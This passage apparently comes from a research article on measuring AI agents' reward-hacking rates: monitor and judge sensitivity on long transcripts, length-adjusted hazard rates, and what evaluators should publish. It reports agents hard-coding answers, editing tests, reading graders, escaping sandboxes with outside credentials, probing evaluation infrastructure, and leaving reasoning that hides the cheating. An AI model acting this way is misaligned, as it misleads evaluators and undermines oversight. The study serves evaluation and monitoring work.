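The drop in sensitivity can't be attributed to length alone. Agents had up to 50 turns on the multi-file problems and 25 on the others, but the multi-file code was also more complex, and the kinds of cheating may have differed. Some misses are also debatable. *EvilGenie* notes that many of the supposed cheats correct a faulty test, which a user might want despite the instruction to leave tests alone. A judge that approves such a correction is counted as missing a cheat, which lowers its sensitivity score.

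*ImpossibleBench* doesn't give a usable false-positive rate. The judges also flagged some runs on the original, solvable problems, but Zhong and colleagues read a sample of these and found that most were real cheating. The share of runs flagged on the solvable problems is therefore only an upper limit on the false-positive rate.

Quan and colleagues found a similar drop a year later with different judges. They compared two collections of transcripts in which agents use tools over many turns with four collections of mostly shorter responses. For the four strongest judges that covered all six collections, sensitivity was 24.7 to 28.4 percentage points lower on the tool-use transcripts. The two groups also differed in the kind of gaming and in how people had labelled the runs, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length either. The weakest judge, GPT-5 Nano, was more accurate on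 the tool-use transcripts than on the other collections.

They also excluded transcripts of more than 32,000 tokens, so the result is weak evidence about runs that last for hours. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on much longer transcripts. Its benchmark, HackBench, has 169 transcripts of agents doing machine-learning research, with a median length of over a million characters, or very roughly 265,000 tokens. The median transcript contains 264 commands, one of which is a hack.

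In HackBench, the judge must name the commands that make up the hack. The best judge, Claude Opus 5, found 73% of them on average, and 70% of the commands it named were correct. GPT-5.6 Sol found 69%, but only 55% of the commands it named were correct. These errors matter when evaluators divide events by exposure, because a judge that flags the right run but names a command near the end would overstate the run's exposure and understate the hazard.

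HackBench can't provide a false-positive rate for runs, because every transcript in it contains a hack. It also doesn't show how accuracy changes with length. Its sensitivity figures may not carry over to ordinary gaming, because a language model inserted the hacks in 128 of the transcripts. The other 41 contain natural hacks, which GPT-5.6 Sol found by screening transcripts in eight parts before people checked them. Natural hacks that the screening missed never entered the benchmark, so the ones included are probably easier to detect than average.

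These tests suggest that sensitivity measured on short programs can greatly overstate a detector's sensitivity on long agent runs. None of them provides a curve for correcting a rate for length.

### Correcting short and long runs separately

The correction formula works for runs of different lengths if the evaluator knows the error rates at each length. Suppose agents game runs at a constant hazard per step, so they game 2% of 50-step runs and 18% of 500-step runs. The judge's sensitivity is 87.5% on the short runs and 46% on the long ones, the midpoints of Claude Sonnet 4's two ranges in *ImpossibleBench*. Its false alarms also occur at a constant rate per step, so it wrongly flags 3% of honest short runs and 26% of honest long ones.

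| | 50-step runs | 500-step runs |
|---|---|---|
| True share gamed | 2% | 18% |
| Share flagged | 4.7% | 30% |
| Corrected with the error rates for that length | 2% | 18% |
| Corrected with the error rates for short runs | 2% | 32% |
| Share left after reviewers remove false alarms | 1.8% | 8.4% |

An evaluator who measured the judge only on short runs would report 32% for the long ones, almost twice the true rate. An evaluator who reviewed every flag but ignored the missed cases would report 8.4% for the same runs, less than half the true rate. The figures from this review give a regression coefficient of 0.70, even though the hazard is constant. Extrapolating them to 5,000-step runs would give 35%, while the true share is 87%.

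The correction is also least precise for long runs. On those runs, the judge's sensitivity is only 20 percentage points above its false-positive rate, so an error of one percentage point in the flagged share changes the corrected rate by five points.

### What small audits can show

The hand check of Thaman's exploit-finding rules covered 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs. Three of the flagged runs were false alarms, and none of the unflagged runs contained an exploit.

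The 6% in Thaman's first result is the share of flags that were wrong, although Thaman calls it a false-positive rate. The correction formula needs the share of honest runs that the rules flagged, which is much smaller. Thaman's overall exploit rate is 6.5%. If 6% of those flags are false, the false alarms are about 0.4% of all runs and about 0.4% of honest runs. If the rules missed nothing, the corrected rate is 6.1%. Using 6% in the formula by mistake would give 0.5%.

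The 50 unflagged runs that were checked showed no gaming, but by the rule of three, up to about 6% of all unflagged runs could still contain it, which is nearly as large as the rate Thaman measured. Unflagged runs make up 93.5% of the total, so the true rate could be almost 12%, and the rules could be missing nearly half of all exploits. Thaman treats the published rates as lower bounds partly for this reason.

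An audit of about 460 unflagged runs with no misses would lower that limit to 0.65% of unflagged runs, a tenth of the measured rate. Even an audit of that size could reveal little about long runs if most of the sampled runs were short. If an audit of 50 unflagged runs included only five long ones and found no gaming in those five, up to 45% of unflagged long runs could still contain gaming. Auditors should therefore draw a separate sample from each range of lengths, even though long transcripts take more time to read.

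Planting hacks in honest transcripts, as Li and colleagues did, measures sensitivity more efficiently than reading random unflagged runs. An auditor may need to read hundreds of those runs to find one missed hack, whereas every planted hack tests the judge. With 100 planted hacks at each length, an evaluator could estimate sensitivity to within about 10 percentage points. Running the judge on the same transcripts before planting the hacks would also give a false-positive rate for each length, if people had first confirmed that the runs were honest.

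## Published rates on a common scale

Publishers of reward-hacking rates rarely report how long each run lasted, but some give a time limit, which sets a lower bound on the hazard. If agents gamed a share p of their runs and no run lasted longer than T hours, a constant hazard must have been at least −ln(1 − p)/T per hour. If some runs ended early, the true hazard is higher, because agents gamed the same share of runs in less time. A time limit can't give an upper bound, because the runs may have been much shorter than the limit.

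Two recent sources give figures without run lengths. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (mid-2026) is the institute's own account of the tests in which GPT-5.4 had the highest rate. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives results from Anthropic's tests of its newest model.

The table lists rates that allow a conversion first, then those that do not. Hazards per agent hour and per human hour cannot be compared because they measure time differently.

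| Source and date | Model | What was counted | Rate per run (95% interval) | Known length | Hazard | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SWE-Marathon*, June 2026 | Nine models | Any attempt | 179 of 1,300: 13.8% (11.9–15.8%) | Limits of 2 to 10 hours | At least 0.015 per agent hour | Running times, sensitivity |
| *SWE-Marathon*, June 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Submitted bypass | 52 of 200: 26.0% (20.1–32.7%) | Limits of 2 to 10 hours | At least 0.030 per agent hour | Running times, sensitivity |
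| *EvilGenie*, May 2026 | Codex with GPT-5 | Hard-coded answers | 1 of 145: 0.7% (0.02–3.8%) | Assumed limit of 10 minutes | At least 0.04 per agent hour | Running times |
| Thaman, May 2026 | o3 | Any of six kinds of exploit | 11.8% of about 275 (8.2–16.2%) | Limit of 15 minutes | At least 0.5 per agent hour | Running times |
| Thaman, May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Any of six kinds of exploit | 0% of about 275 (0–1.3%) | Limit of 15 minutes | No bound | Running times |
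| METR, June 2025 | o3 on HCAST | Reviewed gaming | 0.7% | Estimated average of 74 to 240 human minutes | 0.002 to 0.006 per human hour | Agent running times |
| METR, June 2025 | o3 on RE-Bench | Reviewed gaming | 30.1% | 8 human hours | 0.045 per human hour | Agent running times |
| METR, as reported in *EvilGenie* | GPT-5 on both collections | Probably reviewed gaming | 18 of 789: 2.3% (1.4–3.6%) | Average between 74 human minutes and 8 human hours | 0.003 to 0.019 per human hour | Split between the collections |
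| *SWE-Marathon*, June 2026 | Nine models | Any attempt | 13.8%, as above | 40 to 400 human hours | 0.0004 to 0.004 per human hour | Estimate for each task |
| AISI, mid-2026 | GPT-5.4 | Any attempt | 67 of 475: 14.1% (11.1–17.6%) | None | None | Run lengths |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Any attempt | 37 of 475: 7.8% (5.5–10.6%) | None | None | Run lengths |
| *Reward Hacking*, on Anthropic's tests of April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Hacks on impossible coding tasks | 37.5% (23–54% if 40 runs) | None | None | Run lengths, number of runs |
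| Help Net Security, November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Use of credentials or files outside the sandbox | 3.1% of over 1,800 scenarios (2.3–4.0%) | None | None | Run lengths |

The intervals treat runs as independent, so most are too narrow. Thaman's benchmark gives 275 observations per model because it has 40 task instances with six separately scored steps each, plus 35 chains.

### Three conversions

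*SWE-Marathon* reports a rate of 13.8%, which corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.148. Dividing this by the longest time limit, ten hours, gives 0.015 per hour, and dividing by the shortest, two hours, gives 0.074. The hourly hazard would lie between these figures if every run used its full limit, but many runs stopped early, so it could be higher than 0.074.

The pooled figure averages over large differences between tasks. The Java language server task has a three-hour limit, since one agent timed out on it after 10,800 seconds. Agents gamed that task in 25 of its 61 classified failures, or at least 0.18 per hour, which is more than twice the top of the range for the whole benchmark. They gamed the protein-network task in none of its 61 classified failures.

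In *EvilGenie*, Codex hard-coded answers in one of its 145 runs on sound problems. Assuming a limit of ten minutes per problem, that is at least 0.04 per hour, but with only one event the interval is wide, from 0.001 to 0.23 per hour. The rate in *SWE-Marathon* is 20 times as high per run, but the difference nearly disappears per hour, because 0.04 falls within the *SWE-Marathon* range of 0.015 to 0.074. This depends on the assumed limit. With a limit of 30 minutes, Codex's figure would be 0.014, just below that range.

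The two rates also count different things. *SWE-Marathon* counts any action in the log that looks like an exploit, by any of nine models, whereas the *EvilGenie* figure covers only hard-coding in the final program of one OpenAI agent, Codex. The rate at which GPT-5.5 submitted a bypass in *SWE-Marathon* is more comparable. It is 26% per run, which is 38 times Codex's rate. The hourly rate is 0.030 to 0.15 if the runs used their full time limits, which is 0.7 to 3.6 times Codex's. Here too, most of the difference per run could come from length.

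Other differences between the benchmarks may cancel out. *EvilGenie* leaves its test files open to editing, while *SWE-Marathon* closed the exploits its maintainers knew about, which should make gaming more common in *EvilGenie*. But an agent that games only when it is stuck would have had much less reason to do so in *EvilGenie*, where Codex solved 77% of the sound problems honestly, than in *SWE-Marathon*, where every configuration failed more than 70% of its runs.

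Conversion has the opposite effect on Thaman's rate for o3. At 11.8% per run, o3 looks slightly better than the agents in *SWE-Marathon*. But with a 15-minute limit, its hazard is at least 0.5 per hour, nearly seven times the top of their range and 12 times Codex's figure. If the 15 minutes covered all six steps of a task instance instead of one, each step would have averaged at most 2.5 minutes, and o3's hazard would be at least 3 per hour.

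The environment could explain much of this gap. Thaman's agents could read grading scripts and files that contained answers, and tighter security cut the average rate across all 13 models by 88%. If it cut o3's rate by the same proportion, o3 would game about 1.5% of its runs, or at least 0.06 per hour, which is within the *SWE-Marathon* range. The detection rules are also broad enough to flag any read of the grader's metadata folder. In three of the 50 flagged runs in the audit, the agent had listed a directory without using what it found.

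In the request-ID task, o3 took its shortcut within two tool calls. An agent that looks for a shortcut first will game about the same share of ten-hour runs as of 15-minute runs, so dividing by a short time limit gives a high hourly rate that doesn't apply to longer work. At 0.5 per hour, o3 would game 63% of two-hour runs and 99% of ten-hour runs. No model in *SWE-Marathon* attempted to game more than 28.5% of its runs, although o3 was not among them.

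Claude Opus 4.5's rate of zero per run in the same benchmark doesn't show that it games less per hour than Codex did in *EvilGenie*. Its 275 observations cover at most 69 hours, so by the rule of three the upper limit on its hazard is at least 0.044 per hour. If its runs averaged three minutes, the limit would be 0.22 per hour.

### Projecting to 40 hours

If the hazard is constant, the range for *SWE-Marathon* implies that agents would game between 45% and 95% of 40-hour runs. The lower figure assumes the original runs lasted ten hours, and the upper figure assumes they lasted two. Sampling error widens the range slightly, to between 40% and 97%.

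The projection is lower if agents can game only some of the tasks. The table shows the projected rate for 40-hour runs, assuming the gameable tasks all have the same constant hazard and the others have none.

| Share of tasks that agents can game | If the original runs lasted 10 hours | If they lasted 2 hours |
|---|---|---|
| All | 45% | 95% |
| Three quarters | 42% | 74% |
| Half | 36% | 50% |
| A fifth | 20% | 20% |

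All four rows fit the observed 13.8% exactly. In the last row, agents gamed 69% of the original runs on tasks they could game, so longer runs could raise the rate only a little. If agents always gamed the tasks they could, the rate would stay at 13.8% at any run length.

The last row remains possible even though 15 of the 20 tasks had at least one attempt. That count combines nine models, and each model may have the ability or tendency to game only a few of the tasks. Gaming confined to 36 of the 180 combinations of model and task could still touch 15 tasks. The individual labels that *SWE-Marathon* has released would show how concentrated the attempts are.

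The same projection for Codex in *EvilGenie* gives 81%, with an interval from 4% to more than 99.9%. It extrapolates from one event in ten-minute runs to a run 240 times as long, so it is practically worthless as a forecast.

### The human clock

The *SWE-Marathon* figures give a 1.5% to 14% chance of gaming on a project that would take a person 40 hours, and a 45% to 95% chance on one that an agent works on for 40 hours. Both ranges come from the same 179 runs. They differ because the second project is much larger. At 20 to 40 expert hours for each hour of the time limit, 40 agent hours correspond to 800 to 1,600 hours of expert work.

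The choice of task set matters even more. METR's rates for o3 imply that it would reward-hack between 7% and 20% of 40-human-hour projects if they resembled HCAST tasks, and 83% if they resembled RE-Bench problems. These estimates assume a constant hazard.

The task mix could explain the gap between GPT-5's 2.3% across RE-Bench and HCAST and o3's 30.1% on RE-Bench alone. If METR ran GPT-5 six times on each of the seven RE-Bench problems, its usual number, those runs would make up 42 of the 789. At o3's rates, about 13 of those 42 runs and about five of the 747 HCAST runs would contain gaming, for a total of 18, the number METR found for GPT-5. The published 2.3% is therefore compatible with no improvement over o3, and only the split between the two collections could show whether there was one.

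### Rates without run lengths

AISI asked five models to find a hidden string in a simulated computer network, under rules that limited their methods. The Decoder reports rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. Each model had 475 runs, so the total is 261 attempts in 2,375 runs, or 11%.

Common methods of cheating included searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems that were not the target, and probing the evaluation software for the answer. On one task that a configuration mistake had made impossible, a model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation infrastructure, and set off a security alert. To AISI's knowledge, no cheating went uncaught in its published capability results, so these rates describe attempts to cheat rather than inflated scores.

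Without run lengths, the rates are consistent with almost any hazard. GPT-5.4's 14.1% would match the hourly range for *SWE-Marathon* if its runs lasted two to ten hours, and o3's minimum of 0.5 per hour if they lasted 18 minutes. The tasks are also offensive, unlike ordinary coding, so even a matching hazard would not show that the agents behave alike.

The ranking is uncertain for the same reason. GPT-5.4's rate is nearly twice that of Mythos Preview, but the two models would have the same hazard if GPT-5.4's runs lasted 1.9 times as long. AISI also found no clear trend in cheating per run as capability increased. If more capable models needed half the time for the same tasks, equal rates per run would mean twice as much cheating per hour.

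Anthropic's newest figures use a different numerator, the number of scenarios in which a model used credentials or files from outside its test environment. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). It had tested the model in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off environment meant to contain the agent. Most of the scenarios could be solved only by escaping. Help Net Security reports that the rate fell from 39% for Mythos 5 to 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. It was 5.1% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5.

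Like rates on impossible coding tasks, these rates come from tasks that an agent usually can't complete within the rules, so they don't measure how often the models game ordinary coding tasks. They are more useful for comparing versions. For length alone to explain the fall from 39% to 3.1%, Mythos 5.2 would have to give up about 16 times as quickly as Mythos 5. Giving up sooner may explain part of the drop, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

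A change in the models' awareness of testing is harder to rule out. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than any other recent Claude model except Fable 5.2, which shares the same underlying model. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes behavior in real use harder to predict.

### Does conversion add false precision?

One objection to normalizing by task length is that there is no single hazard rate. The tendency to game varies with the task, the environment and the stage of the run, so a figure such as 0.015 per hour may not describe any agent at any moment. Its apparent precision may also lead readers to apply it to runs of any length. On this view, a percentage per run is less misleading because it reflects only what the evaluator observed.

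The objection is correct about projections. One observed rate is compatible with any rate from 14% to 95% at 40 hours, and calculations from that rate alone cannot narrow the range.

The objection to converting rates is less convincing when the rates are being compared. A reader who compares 13.8% with 0.7% without converting them treats a run of several hours and a run of ten minutes as equal opportunities to cheat. That is correct if agents decide at the outset whether to cheat, but wrong if the risk builds up as they work. Comparing unconverted percentages therefore also makes an assumption about length, though a less visible one.

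Some bounds also hold when the hazard is not constant. For any set of runs, dividing the number of first gaming events by the total hours run before any gaming gives an average rate. o3 gamed in 11.8% of runs lasting at most 15 minutes, so its average rate was at least 0.47 per hour.

The failure analysis in *SWE-Marathon* also gives an upper bound on the hourly rate. It classified 165 of 526 failures as timeouts without signs of gaming. Each of those runs lasted at least two hours, so together they lasted at least 330 hours. Agents gamed 81 of the 526 runs, so the average rate was at most 81/330, or 0.25 gamed runs per hour. No run exceeded ten hours, so the rate was at least 81/5,260, or 0.015 per hour.

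So o3 gamed Thaman's tasks more often per hour than the agents in these failed runs gamed theirs. Sampling error alone probably doesn't explain the difference, since o3's interval starts at 0.33 and the other ends at 0.31. The gap would close only if the judge in *SWE-Marathon* missed nearly half of the gamed runs and the clean hours were at their minimum. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of o3's own tendencies from that of the unprotected files it worked among.

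The same method can't rank Codex in *EvilGenie* against either of them with any confidence, because Codex's rate comes from a single event. A publisher can avoid most of the false precision by rounding rates to one significant figure, writing "at least" where only a time limit is known, and leaving out projections beyond the longest runs in the data.

### What would make a rate convertible

Evaluators could replace these bounds with estimates if they published a few facts about every run, most usefully its total length and the step and time at which gaming first occurred. Readers could then calculate the hazard and see whether it rises or falls during a run.

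The publisher should also report whether each run ended with a submission, the agent giving up, a timeout or a crash. It should give each run's task identifier and category, including whether the agent could read the scorer and whether an honest solution existed. Readers could then standardize the rates and check how concentrated the gaming is in a few tasks.

The last requirement is a separate audit of the detector's sensitivity on short and long runs. Without it, a hazard rate that falls with run length could mean only that the detector misses more reward hacking in long transcripts.

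*SWE-Marathon* comes closest to meeting these requirements. Its developers released the agents' trajectories and a label for every run, and the logs record each action, the token counts and the scorer's result. A reader would still have to find the first suspicious action in each of the 179 flagged runs, because the developers identify it for only three examples. They have not measured how much gaming their audit misses, and they expect that later readings of the same runs could shift the rates by single-digit percentage points, which could be a large change for a rate of 13.8%.

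Thaman promises to release the execution logs, detection rules and analysis scripts, but will withhold part of the grading code to keep the benchmark useful. Because the rules work on logged commands and file reads, anyone with the logs and rules could automatically find when the first exploit occurred in each run. The audit of 50 unflagged runs is too small to estimate detection sensitivity for long chains.

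*EvilGenie* has public code, reports its judges' errors as measured against human review, and separates sound problems from faulty ones. But its judges are given only the final program, so their verdicts don't show when in the run an agent started hard-coding.

AISI already has much of what is needed. Its monitor labels individual actions as well as whole runs, and staff checked it against cheating they had found by hand to estimate how much it misses. Action labels are especially useful here because a model's reasoning often doesn't show when the cheating began. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 left no reasoning for the action in 87% of its cheating cases, and that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the cheating in 40% of its cases.

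The institute has published only the percentages. It could let readers calculate hourly rates for all five models by publishing a table that lists, for each of its 2,375 runs, the model, the kind of task, the length, the ending and the step of the first cheating attempt. The table would not need to include transcripts or describe exploits.
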